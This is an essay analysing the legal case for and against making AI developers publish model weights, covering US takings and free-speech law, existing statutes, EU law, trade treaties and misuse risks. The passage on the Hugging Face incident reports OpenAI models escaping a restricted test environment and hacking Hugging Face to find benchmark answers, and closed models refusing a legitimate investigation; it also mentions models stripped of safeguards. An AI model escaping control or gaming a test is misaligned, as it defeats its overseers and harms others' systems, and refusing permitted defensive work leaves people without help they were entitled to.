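In the United States, a developer forced to publish its weights can argue that the government is taking its property, and perhaps also that it is compelling speech, whereas a developer banned from publishing can argue that the government is restraining its speech. The property argument against forced publication is stronger than the compelled-speech argument, but winning it might get developers a payment rather than an end to the rule, because the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation".

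### Trade secrets as property

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling its pesticides. Federal law let the agency disclose much of the data to the public and use it to judge rivals' applications.

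The Court held that the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause protects trade secrets wherever state law treats them as property. It also held that disclosure destroys this property, even if the owner can still use the information, because the property right is the power to exclude others. The EPA argued that Congress had overridden state trade-secret law, leaving nothing to take. The Court replied that if Congress could do that, the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality". Congress therefore probably couldn't avoid paying AI developers by declaring that existing weights are no longer trade secrets.

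Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's property depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Before October 1972 the law did not guarantee secrecy, so the agency owed nothing for disclosing data submitted then. For the next six years the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, and breaking that guarantee would be a taking unless Monsanto was paid. From October 1978 companies got ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, rivals had to offer to pay for other data they used within 15 years of its submission, and the agency could disclose most safety data at any time. Monsanto kept submitting data on those terms, and the Court held that a company that knowingly does so in exchange for a registration has suffered no taking.

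The 1978 timetable resembles a deposit rule for weights. A legislator could announce that any model launched after a certain date will become public two years later, then argue that whoever launches one has accepted the terms. But the pesticide law mainly opened up test results. It still protected manufacturing processes and some details of ingredients, unless disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. A rule for weights would take more from developers, because it would give away the product itself, while rivals couldn't simply copy a pesticide from its published test results.

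### Selling a product is not a government favour

Monsanto received a licence to sell dangerous chemicals in return for its data. Later courts have been reluctant to treat permission to sell ordinary goods as a benefit given in exchange.

Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, and allowing the state to publish the lists if doing so "could" further public health. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked the scheme in 2002 in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. Reilly*. Judge Torruella's lead opinion weighed the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action, three factors that courts often use when a regulation reduces the value of property. The companies had spent millions of dollars on their formulas, and brands such as Marlboro were worth billions. Publication would have destroyed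 the trade secrets, and Torruella found the benefit to health speculative.

Massachusetts said that companies could avoid the rule by not selling tobacco there. Torruella answered that selling a legal product is not a benefit the state can grant in exchange for trade secrets. He also pointed to milder laws that the companies obeyed without complaint. Texas collected full ingredient lists in confidence, and Minnesota published only the use of certain hazardous ingredients.

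The ruling is less settled than its outcome suggests because the judges divided three ways, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2004) explains. The lead opinion and the dissent applied the same three-factor test but reached different results. The concurring judge thought that an owner's reasonable expectation of secrecy was enough to make disclosure a taking. Under the reasoning of either the lead opinion or the concurrence, a state order to publish a developer's weights would probably count as a taking.

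The Supreme Court took a similar view of sales in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep prices stable, a federal programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government without payment, and in one season the share was 47%. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government fined them about $480,000, the value of the raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court held that the requirement was a taking. It rejected the government's suggestion that growers who disliked the rule could plant different crops or sell their grapes for wine. It also distinguished Monsanto's case in one sentence, on the ground that raisins are a healthy snack and not dangerous pesticides.

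A government defending a release mandate would want frontier models to be treated like pesticides, as products dangerous enough that it can require a licence to sell them. It could point out that the models might help someone attack computer networks or build weapons. But the more dangerous the government says a model is, the harder it becomes to explain why everyone should have a copy.

### A compulsory deposit of books

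The closest case to a deposit rule concerns books. American law requires the owner of a copyright in a published work to send two copies to the Library of Congress within three months, although the Copyright Office usually accepts one. In 2018 the office demanded 341 titles from Valancourt Books, a small press that prints books only when someone orders them and that its founder runs from his home in Virginia. Valancourt replied that sending them would cost more than $2,500 and that it couldn't afford this. The office cut the list to 240 but threatened fines of up to $250 a book, or $60,000 in all, plus the books' retail price.

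In *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Merrick Garland* (2023), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the demand for deposit copies was an unconstitutional taking. The government argued that authors deposit copies in exchange for copyright. That was once true, because an author who failed to deposit could lose the copyright. But copyright is now automatic, and an author who ignores the demand keeps the copyright and faces only a fine. The court asked what extra benefit an owner gets by depositing, and the government couldn't name one.

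The court contrasted this with the deposit required for copyright registration. That deposit is not a taking, even if the book is the same, because registration is voluntary and gives the owner something in return, including the right to sue infringers.

*Valancourt* left two questions open that matter for weights. The court ruled only on physical copies, and taking a digital copy leaves the owner with the original. A rule under which a trustee held the weights in secret forever might be upheld on that ground, since the developer would lose very little. The argument is weaker for a rule that ended in publication, because publication destroys the secret however the copy was delivered. The court also didn't decide whether demanding copies would be lawful if owners could avoid the demand by giving up their copyright at no cost.

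The government is relying on that second question. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) said it disagreed with the ruling but would not ask the Supreme Court to review it. The Copyright Office would instead accept electronic copies and tell publishers they could avoid the duty by abandoning their copyright. A similar offer would mean little to a closed AI developer, which probably has no copyright in its weights to abandon.

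### Designing a real exchange

These cases suggest that a release rule's legal fate would depend on small differences in how legislators wrote it.

| Rule | Most relevant cases | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every model you sell or pay a fine | *Horne*, *Valancourt* | A taking, so the government must pay |
| Publish as the price of a licence to sell any frontier model | *Monsanto* for the government, *Horne* and *Reilly* against | Uncertain |
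| Every developer gets a new exclusive right automatically, and every developer must deposit | *Valancourt* | Probably a taking, because depositing earns nothing extra |
| Developers that deposit get a new exclusive right, and others may decline | *Monsanto*, copyright registration | Probably no taking |

The third rule would have the same flaw as the demand for Valancourt's books if a developer that refused to deposit its weights paid a fine but kept its protection against distillation. To count as an exchange, the protection would have to depend on the deposit. A legislator might easily miss this and think that the protection was fair compensation for releasing the weights.

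The right would also have to be new to the developer, like the rights discussed earlier against distillation and against innocent users of leaked weights. The protection from antitrust law that the Manhattan Institute's brief proposes might count, although a developer might object that it has too little to do with its weights. The lead opinion in *Reilly* quotes the Supreme Court's earlier warning against making people give up constitutional rights for a benefit with little or no relationship to the property.

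An optional rule is therefore the most likely to survive a legal challenge, but closed laboratories would have little reason to opt in. A government that wants their weights should expect to pay for them.

### What the government would have to pay

Just compensation is usually the property's market value when the government takes it, regardless of what it cost to produce. A developer would therefore get very little for a model nobody uses, even if it spent $1 billion building it, and could get far more for a popular model than it spent.

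The illustrative model from the discussion of training costs gives a sense of the sums. It earns a gross profit of $150 million a month at launch, falling by 10% a month, and its developer keeps a fifth of the remaining profit after release. The compensation would be the other four-fifths:

0.8 × ($150 million ÷ 0.1) × e^(−0.1T),

where *T* is the exclusive term in months.

| Exclusive term | Compensation |
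|---|---|
| None | $1.2 billion |
| 12 months | $361 million |
| 24 months | $109 million |
| 60 months | $3 million |

An immediate release would cost the government $1.2 billion, even though the developer would need only $700 million to break even, because the Constitution protects the value of property and not just the owner's investment. A delay would quickly reduce the compensation owed. It might also help the government argue that it owes nothing, since courts have often allowed regulations that take away much more than 7% of a property's value. But that argument works best where the owner keeps the property in a reduced form. In *Monsanto* and the lead opinion in *Reilly*, disclosure ended the property right altogether, and disclosure after a two-year delay would still do so.

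The parties would dispute the numbers. By the twelfth month, they would know that the example model was earning $45 million a month, but not how quickly that would fall. If a judge accepted the developer's claim that profits would decline by 5% a month instead of 10%, the compensation would double to $723 million. The developer would add that its weights reveal something about its next model. The government would reply that open models almost as good were already available, so keeping the weights secret was worth little.

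The government might try to subtract the benefits developers get from openness in general, such as better tools and more outside research, from any compensation it owed. In *Horne*, it argued that growers gained from the higher prices the raisin programme supported. The majority refused to count such general effects as payment. Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would have sent the case back for a lower court to consider them.

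Taxpayers wouldn't have to pay the whole cost. Under the pesticide law, companies that relied on another company's data paid for it, and arbitrators set the amount if the two couldn't agree. Congress could similarly make large companies that host the model pay its developer a royalty for a few years after release. This compulsory licence would be practical for cloud companies with public price lists, but not for people who ran the model privately. The hosts would pass the cost on, so users would lose some of the lower prices that a release was meant to bring.

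Developers would prefer to stop the release, since money can't make published weights secret again, but they would probably fail against Congress. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court said that the lower court should not have blocked the pesticide law, because companies could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards. The Court also left Congress to decide what counts as a public use, even if rivals benefit most directly. The tobacco companies did get an injunction in *Reilly*, but against a state. The Court has since said, in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), that courts should not normally block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation.

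### Whether weights are speech

A successful free-speech claim would be a greater threat to a mandate, because the government can't remedy a First Amendment violation by paying compensation. Developers would first have to persuade a court that weights are speech.

Most of the relevant cases concern bans on publishing. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, and it counted posting the software online as export. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. The panel also held that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publishing it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court took a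 similar view of source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

Publishers of code lost the next major case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program communicated something to people who could read it. But the law targeted what the program did when run, so the government had to meet only an intermediate standard of justification. In 2025 another appeals court, ruling against a distributor of files for 3D-printed guns, declined to treat code as protected merely because it was code. Nobel and colleagues point out that these older restrictions covered narrow kinds of software, whereas some recent proposals would in practice rule out open release of a whole class of AI models.

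Weights are further from speech than any of these programs, since even an expert can't read an argument or an instruction in a list of a trillion numbers. The best argument for protecting them is that researchers exchange weights to discuss how models work, much as programmers exchange code. A developer might also argue that its choices about how a model should answer are editorial, like a newspaper's, but that argument supports protecting the model's answers better than it supports protecting the weights.

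Whether weights count as speech is an awkward question for both sides of the debate about openness, because the answer affects both bans on publishing weights and mandates to publish them. People who defend a right to publish weights often want them to count as speech. If they succeed, a laboratory that keeps its weights private can use the same precedent to resist a mandate, because the right to speak generally includes a right to stay silent. If weights are only machinery, both a mandate and a ban are safer from First Amendment challenges.

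Even if weights are speech, the government may require businesses to disclose some facts. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, it can require them to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service if the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and isn't too burdensome. Unlike ingredient labels and calorie counts, weights fit this description badly because they are the product rather than information about it.

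A deposit rule would be easier to defend than a duty to publish, because the developer would only hand a file to a trustee, without saying anything to the public. Valancourt also claimed that the demand for its books violated the First Amendment. The trial court held that the deposit requirement didn't burden speech, and the appeals court didn't need to decide the point because it had found a taking.

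### The xAI case

A court is now considering both constitutional arguments in a case about a much milder duty. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must address twelve listed topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI sued the state at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. In its complaint, xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI also argues that the law compels speech and is too vague to follow, according to the Institute for Law & AI's commentary on the case.

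In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law*, he accepted that training datasets might be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own secrets too general. In his order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticized "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. But to have a law suspended before trial, a company normally has to show that it is likely to win.

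xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied that transparency is an important governmental interest. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported greater openness in a brief described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Its involvement is a reminder that free-speech advocates don't all regard compelled disclosure as a threat. xAI takes the opposite view. In *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a different case, the company argues that laws compelling speech should typically face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass.

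The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

A victory for California would not settle whether the state could demand weights. A developer can write a general summary of its training data without revealing much, which is partly why xAI struggled to identify what it would lose. A developer ordered to publish its weights could point to a specific file, the encryption protecting it and the revenue that depends on it. If xAI won, the same court would almost certainly strike down a state weights mandate, since it would be strange for the Constitution to protect a summary of the training data but not the model.

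Legislators can reduce the risk to ordinary transparency laws by letting companies black out trade secrets. California did this in SB 53, its law on frontier AI safety, and the Institute for Law & AI calls the exception a safety valve. A weights mandate can't include this exception, because its purpose is to release the trade secret. In Congress, four senators from both parties introduced a transparency bill in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

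### Using laws that already exist

A president who wanted to open a model without waiting for Congress might try to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress has repeatedly renewed. It lets the president make companies prioritise defence contracts, direct the distribution of materials and services, and demand information from industry. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers of powerful models report on their training, safety tests and how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

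The act might let the government obtain a copy of a model for military use if it pays, but it is a poor basis for requiring publication. Its powers exist to strengthen national defence, and publication would give the same model to every foreign army. The act also restricts publication of confidential information that companies supply, unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. A president might try to use that exception in an emergency, for example to let thousands of outside engineers look for a dangerous flaw in a widely used model. The exception could hardly support a rule that every model be published two years after launch.

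Antitrust courts have more experience making companies share technology. But they can act only against a company that has broken the law, and being large or having the best model is not illegal. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that forced sharing can discourage investment and said that companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with. Judges have also hesitated to order companies to share for free. Bell's patents became free because Bell agreed to it, and in *Hartford-Empire v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court let members of an illegal glass-making cartel keep charging reasonable royalties for their patents.

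Modern remedies usually give access to selected rivals. In September 2025 a judge ordered Google, which had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. A court that found an AI company liable for similar conduct might order it to license its weights to a few rivals under strict security. That order would probably come too late to have much effect. The Google remedy came almost five years after the lawsuit began, and the model in the running example would lose 99.7% of its commercial value in that time.

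Upadhyay and colleagues would enforce their analog-model rule partly through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which they describe as already governing the disclosure and transfer of sensitive AI systems. The act mainly lets the Commerce Department forbid transfers or require a licence for them. Nothing in it suggests a power to make a company publish. Under the existing regulations, publishing a technology generally removes it from export control, so using the act to order a release would defeat the act's purpose.

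Commerce could still pressure developers. It showed in June 2026 that it could make Anthropic withdraw two models, and it might tell a developer that licences would come more easily if the developer published a small analog. The developer might agree, as Bell did. A developer that went to court instead would argue that Congress never gave the department this power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic significance. A general release mandate in the United States would almost certainly need a new statute.

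### European law

EU law treats property rights more flexibly. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows the state to take possessions in the public interest, under conditions set by law and with "fair compensation". The Charter also protects intellectual property and the freedom to conduct a business. Fair compensation can be less than market value. In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights held that economic or social reform may justify paying less. The case concerned a law that let long-term tenants in London buy their landlord's property.

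It is debatable whether a trade secret is a possession in this sense. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects companies against theft and dishonest use, but it was written not to create an exclusive right. It also leaves in place any law that requires disclosure in the public interest, so it wouldn't prevent a later EU law from requiring companies to disclose weights.

*Sky Österreich* (2013) is a good guide to how EU judges might reason. A directive required broadcasters with exclusive rights to a football match to let other channels show short extracts in their news, for no more than the cost of providing access. Sky had paid millions for its rights and wanted a share of their value. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that Sky couldn't claim a property right free of this limit, because it had bought the rights after the directive came into force. The court also found the limit on Sky's business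 proportionate, because the extracts had to be short and could appear only in news programmes.

The first half of that reasoning resembles *Monsanto* and would support a mandate that covered only future models. The second half would weaken the case for it, because weights can't be released as a ninety-second extract. Judges would ask whether a milder rule could achieve the same aim. If the aim was safety research, a developer could suggest giving researchers supervised access or publishing an analog model. If the aim was to let anyone build products on the model, only full publication would achieve it, and the delay before release would be the main evidence that the rule was proportionate.

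The AI Act doesn't require developers to publish model weights. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of their training content. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The exemption is a small reward for openness, but it doesn't cover the most powerful models. The European Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, but must keep what it learns confidential. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that their rule could fit alongside the act's transparency duties, but the EU would have to amend the act to add it.

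EU competition law goes further than American law in making dominant companies share. In *Magill* (1995), the Court of Justice upheld an order making Irish and British broadcasters license their programme listings to a magazine that wanted to print a complete weekly guide. Microsoft later had to give competitors the information they needed to make their servers work with Windows. But a refusal to share intellectual property is normally unlawful only if competitors can't do without the property and the refusal would eliminate effective competition and block a new product that customers want. If an AI company had several close rivals, and open models were only a few months behind it, its refusal to share would not meet the first condition. The case for making a laboratory share its weights would be much stronger if it pulled far ahead of the others.

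| Power | Government gets access | Selected rivals get access | Everyone gets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Probably, for defence | Possibly | No clear basis |
| US antitrust law | Not its purpose | Yes, after a violation | Mainly by settlement |
| US export controls | Possibly, as a condition of a licence | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for evaluation | Documentation only | No |
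| EU competition law | Not its purpose | Yes, if they can't compete without it | No |
| A new statute | Yes | Yes | Yes, probably with compensation |

Governments can already get access to models fairly easily because confidential access leaves the trade secret intact. Tobacco companies accepted the Texas disclosure law for this reason, but fought the Massachusetts law, which allowed the state to publish what they disclosed. Access alone could do a good deal for safety, though regulators would then do the research that releasing the weights would open to everyone.

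### Trade agreements

Several trade agreements bar governments from demanding source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada prohibits each country from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a company from another member, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling the software. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, and the EU's agreement with Japan contain similar rules. American software companies asked for these clauses mainly because they feared foreign governments would pass their code to local competitors.

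Weights are probably not source code in the ordinary sense, because no programmer writes them. The North American agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps, which fits the code that runs a model better than it fits the weights, which are numbers the code uses. A developer could reply that a clause meant to stop governments from seizing software would be pointless if they could seize the software's most valuable part. An arbitration panel might sympathise, but it would have to start from the treaty's wording.

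The clauses could still affect a mandate, because a useful release also includes working inference code, which is source code on any reading. Canada could perhaps require OpenAI to publish its weights, but not the program that runs them. It might get around this by asking for a full description of the architecture, from which other people could write their own program.

These clauses protect only foreign companies, so they wouldn't stop the United States from making American developers publish their weights, and most of the leading closed developers are American. The clauses also make exceptions for regulators and courts that need to inspect code in a particular investigation, normally with safeguards against disclosure. Support for the clauses has weakened. In October 2023 the United States stopped promoting one at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to regulate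 technology.

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, limits how legislators could offer new rights in exchange for deposit. It forbids its members to make copyright depend on formalities such as registration. To comply, Congress decided in 1988 to stop requiring authors to print a copyright notice to keep their copyright, as the D.C. Circuit recounts. If Congress made deposit a condition of copyright in weights, foreign developers could argue that the rule broke the convention. A separate right for AI models would avoid this problem.

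Developers might also sue under investment treaties, which let foreign companies claim compensation from a state that expropriates their property. A small country without a Takings Clause could still face a claim for the value of a frontier model.

### When the rule stops at the border and the weights don't

A developer can't avoid every national mandate by moving abroad. If the duty to publish weights applies to any model sold to American customers, a company that moves from San Francisco to London must still comply unless it stops selling to them. A duty that applied only to models trained in the United States would be much easier to avoid, because the company could rent servers abroad. Legislators would therefore want to base the duty on sales, though a developer could still leave a small market rather than comply.

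Once a country obtains a release, it can't keep the benefits at home. Congress worried about this even with pesticide data, so the 1978 law forbade the EPA to give a company's data to foreign or multinational pesticide makers without its consent. Nobody could enforce a similar condition on a public download. If the United States had to pay a developer $361 million for releasing a model after a year, American taxpayers would also be paying for its use in Europe, India and China. The compensation would probably also have to cover the developer's lost sales abroad, since the value of the secret includes them. Several countries could agree to share the cost, but each would be tempted to wait for another to pay.

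A mandate in one country could also require something that another country forbids. Suppose the Commerce Department restricts exports of an American model because the model can find flaws in software, while an EU law requires the developer to publish its weights two years after launch. The developer would have to break one law or withdraw from one market. Because its executives and offices are in the United States, it would almost certainly obey the US restriction and stop selling in the EU.

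The conflict could start well before the release date. If the EU required developers to deposit their weights with a trustee in Brussels on the first day of sale, sending the file there would be an export. The usual exception for published technology wouldn't apply, because the trustee would keep the weights secret. A European deposit rule for American models would therefore need either the US government's permission or a trustee in the United States, where a court could order the trustee not to release the files.

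## Dangerous capabilities and concentrated power

A release mandate would stop developers from holding back models they consider dangerous. Anthropic held one back in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced coding skills, but offered it for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of putting it on general sale. Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that Mythos would shorten the time between the discovery of a software flaw and the first attacks that use it.

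The deposit rule would have worked badly for this launch. Private previews count as customer access, so giving Mythos to a few defenders would have started the exclusive term. Anthropic could have avoided eventual publication only by keeping the model entirely to itself, which would have left the defenders without access.

Once a model is public, users can train away its safeguards or download a copy from which someone else has removed them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site offered more than 6,500 models in July labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face bans models designed for attacks, but that doesn't necessarily cover models without safeguards. The company has also removed one model marketed for attacks while leaving similar ones up. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker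 that determined criminals could remove the safeguards anyway, but that giving everyone such models is a different matter. A mandate to publish weights would eventually add the closed laboratories' models to this supply, so legislators would have to decide what hosts must do about altered copies.

### Attacks with open models

In June 2026, security researchers worried that Z.ai's new open model, GLM-5.2, would make hacking cheaper. The model rivalled leading closed models at roughly half the running cost, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). By the autumn there was some evidence of this trend. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available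 hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

Those resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models. Because attackers can use either open or closed models, the agency's account doesn't show how many attacks depended on open weights. The agency described attacks that were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but no new kinds of attack. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency found that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are noisy for now, which makes them easy to detect, but the agency warned that attackers may develop quieter tools.

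This is reassuring about what a well-run organisation can withstand, but less so about others, which may not adopt the practices that would have stopped an attack. A small clinic with a forgotten server online was safe mainly because nobody had bothered to look for it. AI agents can find such servers with little effort, and the clinic may have no one to fix the problem.

The evidence is also very recent. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the growing number of flaws AI was uncovering. A rule based on the autumn's attacks could be out of date within a year.

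For biological weapons, the evidence consists of tests and expert judgement. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) said that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety. A model can indeed be dangerous before anyone has misused it. But a regulator who can't treat the absence of attacks as evidence has to rely on tests, which measure a model's capabilities more easily than how people will use them.

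### When closed models refused to help

The best example of the case for wide access is Hugging Face's response after an AI agent broke into its systems between 9 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff wanted an AI model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own servers and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. They also didn't have to send the stolen passwords and keys in the log to another company.

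The models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The intruder was also a group of closed models. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, they belonged to OpenAI and included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that the company had never meant to release. They had escaped from a restricted test environment and were looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark. OpenAI staff reportedly began to notice only after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Keeping the weights secret had stopped outsiders from copying the prototype but hadn't kept it under control. A mandate that applied only to models on sale wouldn't have covered the prototype.

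Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He has a commercial interest in open models, but his company's experience supports the point. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that safeguards had hindered defence. Hugging Face was more careful, and wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

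It is also a weak argument for a mandate. The defenders needed one good open model, and Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 voluntarily on 16 June. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, rated its hacking skills as similar to those of a closed model from February. A release rule with a two-year term would have given the defenders models from 2024.

Closed developers can also reduce wrongful refusals by vetting security teams in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Registration wouldn't have solved the confidentiality problem, though, because Hugging Face would still have had to send its stolen credentials to another company.

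### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Some evidence from the UK government supports the open letter's claim that defenders need capable models. In one month, government teams used AI models to search for weaknesses across nine public organisations and fixed every critical one they found. The model fees were £13,000, excluding staff time. The Linux project, which makes the operating system behind most web servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn.

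Amodei doubts that defenders will keep the advantage, and wrote in his statement for Anthropic that broad access seemed at least as likely to favour attackers. His main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas making and distributing a vaccine took years of organised work even in the best case, the American programme against COVID-19.

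In cybersecurity, the NCSC partly agrees with him. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on. The summary of the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. One likely reason is that mistakes do defenders more harm. An attacker whose agent fails ten thousand times loses only the money spent on computing, but a hospital that lets an agent change its own network could shut down a ward.

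Defence therefore depends on more than access to a model. If everyone gets the same model, a bank with a security department will probably be safer overall, but the clinic with the forgotten server probably won't. A mandate would improve security more if the government also paid for someone to find and repair such servers.

### Who controls closed models

Supporters of open weights also worry about who would hold power if only a few companies had capable AI. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) predicts a "digital feudalism" in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to work with tools they rent from a handful of firms and can't inspect or adapt. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also points to the risk of regulatory capture, in which the dominant companies shape the rules to keep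 new competitors out.

Governments gain control over closed models too. The export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June restricted access by nationality. Anthropic had no practical way to apply that rule to a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web. A company in Lisbon that had built its business on one of those models lost its main tool overnight because of a decision in Washington, whereas a published model would have kept running.

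A laboratory's claims about danger are hard for outsiders to judge because they can't check them without the weights. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, partly because it was less capable than the closed GPT-5 that followed two days later. Meta cited "novel safety concerns" when it suggested that it might keep its best models to itself. These concerns may well be sincere, but keeping the best models closed is also the most profitable choice.

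In *Balance of power*, the essay that proposed the tax on closed technology, Buterin takes this fear further. He argues that modern technology rewards scale, so large companies and governments keep growing stronger unless something spreads their tools around. He accepts that spreading these tools lets more people do serious harm, so he proposes investing in defensive technology that everyone can use, such as secure software, early detection of new diseases and air filters that remove viruses. If attacks are difficult even for people with powerful AI, society has less need for a central authority to decide who may have it.

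Buterin's argument is persuasive as a long-term plan, but it makes safe dispersal depend on defences that have to be built first. Software updates can reach a billion devices in a week, but fitting better ventilation in every school would take many years, and a law with fixed publication dates would release models whether or not that work was finished. His reasoning supports tying release to the state of defences better than it supports a copyright-style term.

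People also disagree about how long to delay publication. A two-year delay is useless to those who want to counterbalance the leading laboratories, because they need models nearly as good as the laboratories' own, while those who worry about pandemics want the longest delay possible. The greatest concentration of power may be in models that are never sold, like OpenAI's prototype.

Publishing weights doesn't remove every central point of control either. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that a government can reach open models through the companies that distribute and run them, such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He sees this as an advantage because it would let the United States enforce a ban on models that failed safety tests. Someone who favours open weights as a protection against governments would see it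 as a weakness.

### Compared with what is already available

MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked an open Chinese model without safeguards how to make a polio virus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. Whether this matters depends on whether the answer was correct and whether Yoon could have got the same help from a textbook, a search engine or an older model. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do.

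*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it. Researchers made versions of the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking, then compared them with other open and closed models. The altered versions did worse than o3, an OpenAI model already sold as a closed service. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published it.

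Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this standard keeps shifting and that OpenAI judged itself. Suppose a regulator approves any model that is at most 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public. After ten releases, each at the limit, the most dangerous public model could be 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as dangerous as the one at the start, even though no single decision looked reckless. A regulator could prevent this by also setting a fixed limit that no release may exceed.

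Under a release mandate, a regulator should compare a closed model only with models that the public can already download. Counting closed models as already available treats access through a monitored service as equal to owning an unrestricted copy. It would also be circular, because the closed model is the one the law would require the developer to publish.

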